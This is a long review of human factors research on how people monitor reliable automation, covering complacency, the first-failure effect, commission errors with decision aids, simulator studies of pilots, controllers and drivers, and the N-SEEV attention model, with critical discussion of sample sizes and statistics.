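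If competing tasks impair monitoring, automating one of them should help. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, participants monitored the gauges by hand while automation took over the joystick task for ten minutes at a time. They caught more malfunctions and responded faster during those periods, but the benefit to accuracy disappeared with practice. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays under low and high workload, and they missed more failures when the workload was high.

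Prinzel let participants decide whether to hand the joystick task over to automation when the work became harder. He had divided 30 people, most of them trainee or qualified pilots, by self-efficacy, their confidence that they could monitor well. None of the confident participants handed the task over, while 87 per cent of the less confident ones did, and the less confident group then performed better. Prinzel suggested that handing over one task had freed attention for the gauges. That is plausible, but people who choose to delegate may differ in other ways from people who refuse, so the comparison is weaker than if the experimenter had decided who got help.

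### Moving the gauges

In the 1993 experiment the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so participants may have missed failures because they were looking at the joystick target in the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this by putting the gauges in the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the same three tasks for four half-hour sessions over two days. For six of them the automation's reliability was constant at 87.5 per cent, and for the other six it alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent. Even with the gauges in the centre, only the group with constant reliability monitored poorly.

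Duley and colleagues went further in 1997 and superimposed the gauges on the joystick task, so that a participant looking at one was also looking at the other. Monitoring was still poor, as in the earlier experiment. Together, the two experiments suggest that poor monitoring depends partly on what people take in from a display, not just on where they look. Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-movement data suggest the same.

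Rearranging the screen might therefore do little to help a supervisor. Display design may still matter, since both experiments moved the gauges without making failures more conspicuous. In the original simulation, the green light stayed on during a failure, and a display that drew attention to the pointer itself might have worked much better in any position.

### Replications and the missing group

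Later experiments have mostly found again that people monitor automation better when its reliability alternates than when it stays constant. Many of them had no group with constant low reliability, however, so they cannot show that constancy is responsible for the difference. In Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with central gauges, the alternating machine was less reliable on average and failed 27 times an hour, against 12 for the constant one. Its users might have monitored better because its reliability changed, because its reliability was lower, or because they got more practice at catching failures.

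Prinzel explains that researchers dropped the group because people in the earlier work had performed equally poorly at both constant levels. That null result came from comparing two groups of six people, and later experimenters who accepted it stopped collecting the data that could have overturned it.

Prinzel's own experiment has the same limitation. His monitoring score averaged the catch rate with the share of non-failures that people correctly left alone, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance. Participants scored 0.86 with variable reliability and 0.77 with constant reliability. If false alarms were negligible, those scores correspond to catch rates of about 71 and 54 per cent. But the difference came from the less confident participants, who scored lower with constant reliability than any of the other three groups, and each group contained only seven or eight people.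 The scores also did not change significantly over the four sessions, whereas the gap in the 1993 experiment grew with time.

The largest direct replication, Singh, Singh and Saha's *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (2007), found a smaller gap. It tested 80 people, again without a constant low group. Over an hour, participants with variable reliability caught 59 per cent of failures, and those with constant high reliability caught 41 per cent. This 18-point difference is little more than a third of the 1993 difference. Small experiments with striking results tend to overestimate effects, so 18 points may be nearer the truth, although the 2007 participants also worked for half as long.

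Over the hour, the share of failures that participants caught fell by 23 to 40 per cent in the constant condition but by no more than about 5 per cent in the variable one. Half of the participants had practised with the automation for 30 minutes beforehand and half for 60. The longer practice made participants faster but did not help them catch more failures.

Singh and colleagues also found that people whose automation varied in reliability raised more false alarms. This complicates the usual interpretation of their extra catches, because alternating reliability may have made them readier to press a key (a lower response criterion, in signal detection terms) as well as, or instead of, making them look more carefully. A lower criterion can still be useful when a missed failure is serious and a false alarm does little harm. It would be much less useful where each false alarm means rejecting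 correct advice or stopping a production line.

Experiments that vary only the level of constant reliability contradict the 1993 null result. In another 1993 study, May and colleagues compared several levels and found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower. Even at low reliability, people did worse than when they monitored by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh assigned 120 people to automation with low, moderate or high constant reliability, and those with high reliability missed more failures. Their experiment had several times as many people at each level as the 1993 experiment that found no effect, so it was far more likely to detect one.

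In 2004 Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 design with all of its conditions and found that both the level of reliability and its constancy affected monitoring. Participants whose automation had constant high reliability monitored worst, yet they did not rate it as more trustworthy than the other participants rated theirs. This casts some doubt on the view that people miss failures because they trust the machine too much.

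*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) reported two studies in which trust rose with reliability, and people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. Monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as people gained experience, especially when the display was demanding, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson's participants had recovered with practice. The difference may come from the level of reliability. At 87.5 per cent, a participant meets 12 failures an hour and has many chances to learn from them. Bailey used levels closer to those of real systems, where failures are too rare to give many such chances.

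The evidence that high reliability causes poor monitoring is thus stronger than the 1993 experiment alone would suggest. Constant reliability plausibly has a separate effect, but the experiments that isolate it had only about two dozen participants each.

### What "variable" means

In nearly all of these experiments, "variable" automation alternates every ten minutes between mediocre and poor reliability, a difference of 31 percentage points. Few real systems behave like that. A participant who caught 82 per cent of failures would notice one or two in a more reliable block and five or six in a less reliable one, so she would easily realise that the automation had bad periods.

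The benefit of variable reliability may therefore come from the bad periods rather than from change itself. Seven failures in ten minutes give a person a reason to look, and the habit may last into the next block. One could test this with a machine that alternated every ten minutes between correcting 13 and 15 of 16 malfunctions. Its average reliability would equal that of the constant high machine, but people would see three failures in some blocks and one in others. If they monitored no better than with the constant machine, the benefit would seem to depend on a noticeably bad period.

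Reliability can also depend on context. A driving system might work well on motorways and badly in heavy rain, so its average reliability over a month is a poor guide to the risk at any moment. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied this kind of variation in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. Work on the subject suggests that people are more prone to complacency when nobody explains why the automation behaves as it does. Someone who knows the conditions in which a machine is unreliable can save their checking for those conditions. Consistency then helps, because a machine that always fails in the rain is easier to supervise than one that fails equally often but at random.

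Reliability can vary across machines as well as over time. In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment, participants supervised displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent side by side. A supervisor who divided attention rationally would generally look most at the display that failed most often, if failures on each were equally serious. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Every failure in the 1993 simulation was a miss, so the rates at which its participants caught failures may be a poor guide to how well people detect false alarms.

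### Noticing that a machine has become worse

Automation can also become less reliable without warning. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, asked how large a loss of reliability must be before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first saw the aid judge 60 to 100 screens with 75 or 90 per cent reliability. They then checked its verdicts on another 100 screens, for which its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become worse. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and misses in others.

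Tan and colleagues calculated the loss of reliability at which participants had a 50 per cent chance of having reported a decline. After 80 screens, this loss was 4.1 points for the aid that began at 75 per cent reliability and 5.6 points for the aid that began at 90 per cent. After 100 screens, the figures were 2.5 and 4.6 points. Before 80 screens, the difference between the two aids was not statistically reliable.

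The fitted model does not support the simple conclusion that people are worse at noticing a decline in a more reliable machine. The table shows the model's estimate of a typical participant's chance of having reported a decline by the hundredth screen.

| Actual loss of reliability | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

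With the less reliable aid, people reported a decline in almost a third of the cases where none had happened. This greater readiness to report a decline partly explains why they needed a smaller loss to report one 50 per cent of the time. If a report after a 5-point loss counts as a hit and a report after no loss as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.0 for the less reliable aid and 1.5 for the more reliable one. People using the more reliable aid were better at telling a decline from no decline, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. Tan and colleagues also interpret the pattern as a more conservative criterion among people using the more reliable aid, and their original analysis found that reports about that aid were slower but more accurate.

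There is a statistical reason for the greater accuracy. The same drop in reliability is easier to recognise when an aid made fewer errors before the drop. Over 100 screens, a fall from 90 to 85 per cent raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15, and a fall from 75 to 70 per cent raises it from 25 to 30. Both increases are five errors, but chance alone makes the count vary by about three errors (one standard deviation) for the aid that starts at 90 per cent and by more than four for the aid that starts at 75 per cent.

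Declines took a long time to detect with either aid. After 20 screens, the estimated loss needed for 50 per cent detection was 18 points for the less reliable aid and 16 for the more reliable one. Both figures are larger than any loss in the experiment, so they are extrapolations. Such high figures are unsurprising, because a 10-point loss adds only two errors, on average, to the first 20 screens.

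These participants also had unusually good conditions for the task. They examined every verdict, knew that the aid might get worse, and did not have to steer an aircraft at the same time. A decline is much harder to detect in a very accurate machine. If reliability fell from 99 to 98 per cent, a person who checked 100 cases would expect to find two errors instead of one, but would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding two or more even if reliability had stayed at 99 per cent. To detect the decline four times out of five, while wrongly reporting one no more than 5 per cent of the time, the person would need to check about 900 cases and recognise every error in them. A gradual decline would be even harder to detect, because the person's idea of normal performance could shift with it.

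Researchers have also studied how well people judge a machine's reliability when it isn't changing. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines whether users' estimates follow real differences in reliability and whether they match its true level. It varies how much users see of a decision aid and how noticeable the aid's errors are. Someone could correctly judge one aid to be more reliable than another and still underestimate both. People often seem to underestimate an aid's reliability. *Type of automation failure* (2004) confirmed this tendency and found that false alarms reduce people's trust more than misses do.

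People are less likely to underestimate an aid's reliability when its errors are easy to overlook. In the 1993 simulation, automation with constant high reliability failed on six of the 48 malfunctions in a half-hour session, making it 87.5 per cent reliable. A participant who caught only a third of those failures could reasonably have concluded that it was 96 per cent reliable.

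## Laboratory experiments on the first failure

In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, even the more reliable machine failed about 12 times an hour. In practice, a person who supervises a reliable machine may wait months for its first failure. To get closer to that situation, several researchers designed experiments in which each participant encounters only one or two automation failures.

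### One observation per person

The single-failure design is more realistic, but it gives the experimenter much less information. Each participant faces only one failure, whereas everyone in the 1993 experiment faced at least 20. Suppose that 75 per cent of people would catch a failure early in a session and only 50 per cent would catch it late. With 20 people in each condition, an experimenter would have less than a 40 per cent chance of finding a significant difference, and would need nearly 60 in each for an 80 per cent chance. One miss is also weak evidence about an individual, since someone who catches 80 per cent of failures in the long run still has a 20 per cent chance of missing any given one.

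Repeating the failure changes what the experiment measures, because participants who have experienced one failure start to expect others. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of simulated cars whose steering automation fails without warning, notes that reliable estimates of how people respond require several repetitions, but that participants who keep seeing the same few failures may become highly practised at handling them.

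### Failures that come early or late

Molloy and Parasuraman used the flight simulation again in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). One group did the joystick, fuel and engine tasks together, a second group only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The single failure came in either the first or the last ten minutes of a 30-minute session.

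Only about half of the people with three tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early. People who only monitored the engine caught it equally often either way, even though the automation had worked correctly for just as long. So a long run of correct performance did not weaken monitoring by itself, at least over half an hour. This fits the attention theory, in which people come to neglect monitoring because other tasks compete with it.

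But the people with the simple vigilance task also did worse late in the session. That decline resembles the one Bainbridge described for displays on which very little happens, and it suggests that some of the late misses among the people with three tasks came from time spent watching, regardless of how reliable the automation had been. It is less clear why a simple display should wear people down when engine gauges did not, but perhaps the gauges gave them more to do.

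Molloy and Parasuraman also found that people doing three tasks were worse at detecting the single failure of the engine automation than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. If malfunctions were frequent under manual control, as they were in the 1993 experiment, that could explain part of the difference. People may miss a single failure both because it is rare and because a machine normally handles it.

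Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the wait for a failure to three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and the experimenters tested whether they would detect the single failure. The article appears to describe the same two studies as Bailey's dissertation, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. Bailey reported that monitoring declined with experience, but more experience also meant a longer period without failures, more practice and possibly more boredom, so it is unclear which of these caused the decline.

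### Whether the first failure is the hardest

The "first-failure effect", which Merlo, Wickens and Yeh described in 2000, is people's tendency to handle a machine's first failure, after a run of correct performance, worse than its later ones. A low catch rate on the first failure is evidence of the effect only if people handle later failures better. It also helps to know how well they would have handled the same event without automation.

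The evidence is mixed. In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found support for the effect in a simulated command and control task. Wrong recommendations in that task made people's decisions less accurate than those of people working without an aid. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew found less consistent evidence in 2000.

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. One of the students' tasks was to notice when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had an aid that pointed out 22 of the 24 such pairs. It missed one pair in the first half-hour and another in roughly the last 15 minutes. The other students watched the same aircraft without the aid.

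| | First pair the aid missed | Second pair the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid who noticed the pair | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Students without the aid who noticed the pair | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to notice, with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Average time to notice, without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The aid made almost no difference to how many students noticed the pairs. At the first failure, students with the aid took twice as long as those without it, which was a significant difference. The difference at the second failure was not significant.

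After the first failure, the average response time of students with the aid fell by only about two seconds. The gap between the two groups closed mainly because the students without the aid became slower as the session went on, so the experiment gives less evidence that participants learned from the first failure than Prinzel's summary could suggest. The aid had pointed out no more than five pairs in the session before it missed one, so the slow first response did not follow a long correct run. Response times to the first failure also varied far more among students with the aid than among those without it, and a few students with the aid took very long.

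Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students stayed alert because the instructions made backing up the aid an important part of the job. In the 1993 experiment, the experimenters instead told participants to focus on the other two tasks. The students also had longer to respond, because a pair of aircraft stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, whereas a gauge in the flight simulation reset itself after ten. With a ten-second deadline, many of the slow responses would have counted as misses. Thackray and Touchstone doubted that a two-hour session could settle the question for systems that almost never fail.

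### Following a wrong diagnosis

In these monitoring experiments, the machine failed to handle or report a problem. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied what happens when an aid gives wrong advice for the first time, which can lead to a commission error.

The participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and they had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs were hidden until participants clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

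In the first experiment, 14 people worked without help and 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For a third of these 42, the aid did nothing else. For another third, it also recommended what to do, and for the rest, it carried out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told all 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before acting on it. Over two hours, the aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

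Eighteen of the 42 people with the aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose. Both groups had encountered the same number of faults, so the rarity of faults cannot explain the difference, although a wrong diagnosis from the aid was rare.

Even so, the aid did more good than harm. People who used it diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, while people without it diagnosed about 91 per cent correctly. Across all 19 faults, people with the aid averaged about 18.6 correct diagnoses and the others about 17.3. The balance would be different if the one fault the aid got wrong had been much more dangerous than the rest.

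The three versions of the aid led to similar numbers of commission errors (six, seven and five out of 14), but the groups were too small to reveal a modest difference. The version that carried out repairs did affect how people checked. Participants could distinguish some faults only by intervening in the system and watching the result, and those with this version tended to skip that step. They also accepted diagnoses sooner, after about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the others.

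Manzey and colleagues had worked out in advance which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. This standard, based on Moray and Inagaki's idea of an optimal observer, let them measure neglect separately from missed failures. On average, participants opened 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings, and the figure stayed steady over the two hours. They opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than complacency.

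Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had left their check incomplete. An employer who audited the click records would have judged those 11 to be careful checkers.

### Looking but not seeing

When the aid was wrong, the people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the second group had mostly looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in, which they called "looking but not seeing". Inattentional blindness is a similar failure, in which people miss something even though their eyes are on it.

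The extra time may be a result of noticing the contradiction rather than the reason people noticed it. Before the wrong diagnosis, the two groups spent equally long on each reading, so nobody could have predicted from those times who would miss the error.

A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. All 88 participants used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had checked, and how the critical readings related to each other.

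Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

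Four people are not much evidence, and memory could also explain their answers. People who accept a diagnosis may fill gaps in memory with what it implies, and those who find a contradiction have a reason to remember it. But the experimenters asked within moments of the decision, so participants had little time to forget, and the first experiment supported the same conclusion with a different measure.

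Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had completed the check. Software that made everyone open all the necessary readings would therefore have prevented at most 13 of the errors. To prevent the others, a designer would have to make people use the readings, for example by asking them to enter their own diagnosis before showing the aid's.

Another possible remedy is to add a second aid that does less of the work, such as one that highlights relevant information without recommending a decision. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined this combination in simulated air traffic control. It concludes that having both aids could help people when the more automated one fails, as long as the simpler one remains reliable. If the simpler aid fails too, having both could do harm.

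### Never having met a failure

When an automated aid first fails, it has usually been correct for a long time, and the person using it has never seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues varied these two factors separately in their second experiment. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. For half of the participants, the session also began with a wrong diagnosis, so the one at the end was their second. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could anticipate when the session would stop.

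The table shows how many people in each group of 22 followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant, but it is borderline in an exact test on the same counts. If the early failure had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 5 per cent of the time.

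The longer run did not make errors more common. Among people who had never seen a failure, fewer followed the aid after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. With only 22 people in each group, the counts don't rule out that a longer run raises the error rate by around ten percentage points. Twenty diagnoses in two hours is also short compared with months of daily use. The experiment gives some reason to think that never having seen a failure matters more than the length of the run, but only for runs this short.

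An early failure could help in three ways. It shows people that the aid can be wrong. The experimenters had already told everyone this, so if this explains the benefit, people learned more from experiencing a failure than from being told about the possibility. An early failure also gives people practice in handling a wrong diagnosis, and it lowers the reliability they have observed.

Participants could not overlook the failure for long, which probably mattered. If they ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red and they had to control the system by hand until the correct repair was complete. People might learn much less from an early failure in the flight simulation, where a missed failure resets itself.

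The share of people who follow the first wrong diagnosis varies widely even within this line of research. It was 43 per cent in the first experiment and 20 per cent in the second, where participants had an additional practice session. In two earlier studies by Manzey's group, which also used a simulated life-support system, 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The rate from any one of these experiments is therefore not a reliable estimate for first failures in general.

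### How trust and checking recover

Manzey and colleagues expected two feedback loops to govern how people use an aid. In the positive loop, which is the spiral in the attention theory, correct advice raises trust, and trust and neglect then reinforce each other until something goes wrong. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and people check more. The team expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one correct diagnosis.

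Earlier work supported that expectation. In a 1992 study using a simulated process plant, John Lee and Neville Moray found that even a single failure could lower people's trust considerably. In 1994 they also considered people's confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. The same loss of trust may lead a confident operator to take over but an unsure one to leave the automation running.

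Manzey and colleagues followed trust and checking over two hours in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. Participants rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell sharply to slightly below its starting level when the aid failed. In the group with an early failure, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. A second failure reduced trust again, but by less than the first.

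People who had met an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 per cent in the other group. They kept this up for the whole session even as their trust recovered, so anyone judging how carefully they worked by their trust ratings would have expected their checking to decline.

The results support only part of the positive loop. Trust rose with correct advice, but the share of necessary readings that people opened did not fall significantly in either group. Two hours may have been too short, or the loop may affect how attentively people read before it affects what they open, which a record of clicks would not show.

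Manzey and colleagues credit the more thorough checking with reducing commission errors, but the link is weak. They compared checking only in the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, where three people who had not experienced an early failure followed the wrong advice, as did two who had. The difference was larger between the groups with five correct diagnoses, at six people against none, so the early failure may have protected people in some way other than making them open more readings.

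The lasting effect on checking is also hard to reconcile with a simple theory of learned non-response. In the illustrative calculation based on Farrell and Lewandowsky's model, most of the benefit of acting manually disappears within about ten malfunctions. In this experiment, one failure still affected checking 20 diagnoses later. However, these participants had to respond to every diagnosis, even if only to confirm it, and they practised checking each time they checked one. People don't get this practice when their machine requires no response.

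## Simulator studies with trained operators and drivers

Most of the people who overlooked a drifting gauge or followed a wrong diagnosis in the laboratory were students or other novices who had just learned the task. Professionals might do better because they have scanned their instruments for years and know what a fault looks like, or worse because they have seen the equipment work for years. Researchers have tested pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers in simulators and on test tracks. But professionals are hard to recruit, so many experiments are small, and few vary the automation's reliability while keeping everything else the same.

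### Pilots and air traffic controllers

In 1998 Singh, Molloy and colleagues gave pilots and non-pilots the same multi-task flight simulation and found complacency in both groups. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider literature and also concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. However, the 1998 simulation used a joystick and four gauges on a computer screen, which only loosely resemble a cockpit. The task was unfamiliar to the pilots, and much of their skill may not have applied.

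In a more realistic flying study in 2001, Galster and Parasuraman tested instrument-rated pilots in a simulator with a type of alerting system used in real aircraft. The system displays engine readings and warns the crew of faults. The pilots caught fewer engine malfunctions with it than when they monitored the engines themselves. This is evidence that an alerting system can make pilots less watchful, but it doesn't show whether a more reliable system would have a larger effect.

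In related experiments, instrument-rated pilots in a light-aircraft simulator benefited when automation took over tasks and handed them back according to the pilot's workload, instead of working the same way throughout. This supports the idea that unchanging automation is bad for monitoring. But the experiments concern how pilot and machine divide the work, and the machine may be equally reliable under either arrangement.

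Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposal under which pilots would share decisions that controllers now make. A decision aid warned the controllers of conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In a second experiment, the aid missed one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict better when they worked without the aid.

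The evidence for this second result is weak. The comparison had a p-value of 0.14, so if the aid made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in seven. Metzger and Parasuraman considered the difference practically important because the controllers always used the unreliable aid last, after practice that should have helped them. However, tiredness late in a session would have had the opposite effect.

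The controllers who missed the conflict fixated on the radar less often than those who caught it, which may explain why they missed it. But a controller who has noticed a conflict will also keep looking at it, which could account for some of the difference. In Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's experiments, by contrast, most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed. Looking less often may matter more when the aid gives no warning than when it gives a wrong diagnosis.

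### Drivers who watched and did nothing

In *Automatisch rijden*, a lecture on automated driving, De Waard discussed an experiment that he and three colleagues had published in 1999. Twenty people drove a simulated car by hand and on an automated highway, where computers kept cars in a tight line. On one ride the automation failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 0.1 metres from the vehicle in front. Half of the drivers did not respond. About three more responded too late, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review.

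The drivers rated this ride as the riskiest, so at least some of those who did nothing had noticed the danger. Some may have expected the car to correct the problem itself. On other rides the automation was set to follow only a quarter of a second behind the car ahead, about seven metres at 100 km/h, so a small gap was not clear proof of a fault. No driver faced the same emergency while driving manually. With 20 drivers, the true share of non-responders could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

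In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 106 drivers in real cars on a test track. They wanted to find out how to keep drivers engaged when automation is highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes of automated driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid because the automation did not.

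The system's reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. This differs from the "looking but not seeing" of Manzey's students, because a driver can see a stationary car and still expect the automation to brake. Neither cameras that track a driver's gaze nor sensors in the steering wheel can detect this expectation. Victor and colleagues recommended that designers either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must be active.

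In another test-track experiment, 36 people rode in a car that appeared to drive itself. They glanced at a box in the car's lane, but most neither intervened nor prepared to. They didn't need to, because the car braked or steered to avoid it. But at first the two experiments would have looked much the same from the driver's seat, with an obstacle ahead and a car that had not yet reacted. A driver who waits to see whether the automation will respond loses time she would need to respond herself.

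Neither track experiment shows that high reliability caused the inaction, because neither included a comparison with drivers whose automation had failed more often over the first 30 minutes. Victor and colleagues do show that a person can meet a demanding monitoring standard, with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and still not prevent the crash. Many of these drivers were not complacent under the definition that counts people as complacent only if they monitor too little.

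### How often pilots miss the unexpected

In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 experiments from realistic flight simulators to get more data than one surprise per pilot can provide. In each experiment, pilots met something unexpected, such as an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near their path or a warning light on the instrument panel. The team totalled the noticed and missed events across all the experiments, so larger experiments counted for more. Pilots missed 32 per cent of these events.

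The table shows the miss rates for the first unexpected event a pilot met and for later ones. The bottom row includes some experiments that did not report both expectancy and location.

| Where the event appeared | First event | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| All events | 48% | 29% |

Pilots missed the first event more often than later ones only when it was outside the window. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), a companion analysis of 26 experiments, suggests that pilots see more equipment faults than runway obstructions in ordinary flying, so the first fault inside the cockpit surprised them less. The journal article more cautiously suggests that the experiments being compared may have differed in other ways.

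One such difference probably exaggerates the 27-point gap for outside events. More of the first-event experiments used a "highway in the sky", a display on the instrument panel that draws the flight path as a route for the pilot to follow. The display holds pilots' attention, and they missed 55 per cent of first outside events with it and 33 per cent without it. The 33 per cent rate is only ten points above the rate for later events, so the display, rather than surprise, may account for much of the gap.

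The effect of location is also uncertain. In the journal article, pilots missed more events inside the cockpit (39 per cent) than outside (29 per cent). *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same project, reports the opposite, with 19 per cent missed inside and 55 per cent outside. The conference paper's figures may be mistaken, because its own summary describes an advantage for events in the forward view, which agrees with the journal article.

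Most of these events were not automation failures. Pilots missed many runway obstructions even though no automated system was responsible for keeping the runway clear. The pooled rates therefore support the claim that people miss unexpected events, whether or not reliable automation has made them less watchful. Many of the experiments also tested one pilot flying alone, and a crew of two would probably miss fewer events.

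Catching errors in air traffic control instructions is closer to the job of checking a reliable source. In four experiments, some of the instructions contained errors, and Hooey and colleagues compared how often pilots caught them. Pilots missed 69 per cent of the errors when the instruction arrived only as text on a screen, 38 per cent when they also heard it, and 33 per cent when they only heard it, though the last figure came from 18 pilots in a single experiment.

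Detection also depended on the kind of error. Some instructions were impossible, such as to climb to an altitude below the aircraft's present one. Others were inappropriate, such as to turn onto a taxiway that another aircraft already occupied. When pilots had only the text, they missed 54 per cent of the impossible instructions and 85 per cent of the inappropriate ones. Pilots who both read and heard the inappropriate instructions still missed half of them. An impossible instruction contradicts the pilot's own instruments, while an inappropriate one makes sense until the pilot compares it with the traffic outside.

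### Calculating what a pilot will notice

Researchers cannot run pilots through every cockpit that a designer might propose, so Wickens's team developed a computer model, N-SEEV, to estimate miss rates. It first simulates where a pilot looks. Each part of the cockpit attracts the eye according to four quantities:

attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much something stands out from its background. Effort rises with the distance the eye must travel. Expectancy is how often the pilot expects something to change in a given place. Value is the importance of a task multiplied by the information's relevance to it. Each quantity can have a different weight.

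The simulated eye moves twice a second. At some point the program adds an event, such as a grey circle outside the window, and records how long the eye takes to reach it. If this takes more than 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. The eye's distance from the event varies by chance, so the team ran each scenario 1,000 times to get a miss rate.

A simplified calculation shows why expectancy has a large effect. In 7.5 seconds the eye makes 15 fixations. If each fixation independently has a 10 per cent chance of landing on the event, the chance of missing it is 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21 per cent. If low expectancy halves the chance per fixation to 5 per cent, the miss rate rises to about 46 per cent. These figures happen to be close to the pooled miss rates for later and first events outside the window, respectively.

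Wickens and colleagues compared the model's predictions with six of the pooled miss rates. The predictions were within 14 percentage points of all six rates and within seven points for four of them, and the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.73. This is encouraging because the model's settings came mainly from other data. But with only six rates, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten.

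Wickens and colleagues also chose the six conditions after seeing the data, partly because those conditions showed large effects, and they concede in the conference paper that the validation was "postdictive". They had no firm reason for the 7.5-second limit except that it fitted the results. The model also underestimated the effect of expectancy. One possible reason is that more of the first-event experiments used the highway display. Another is that a first failure may differ in kind from an infrequent one, because the pilot may never have considered that it could happen, rather than thinking it unlikely.

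N-SEEV is closely related to Moray's idea of monitoring as sampling. It predicts that as failures become rarer, people will look less often at the place where a failure would appear, and it roughly estimates how many failures they will miss as a result. The value term predicts that higher stakes would partly offset this. But the model assumes that people notice an event if they look at it in time, so it would count Victor and colleagues' 21 drivers as successes, since all of them were looking at the object they hit.

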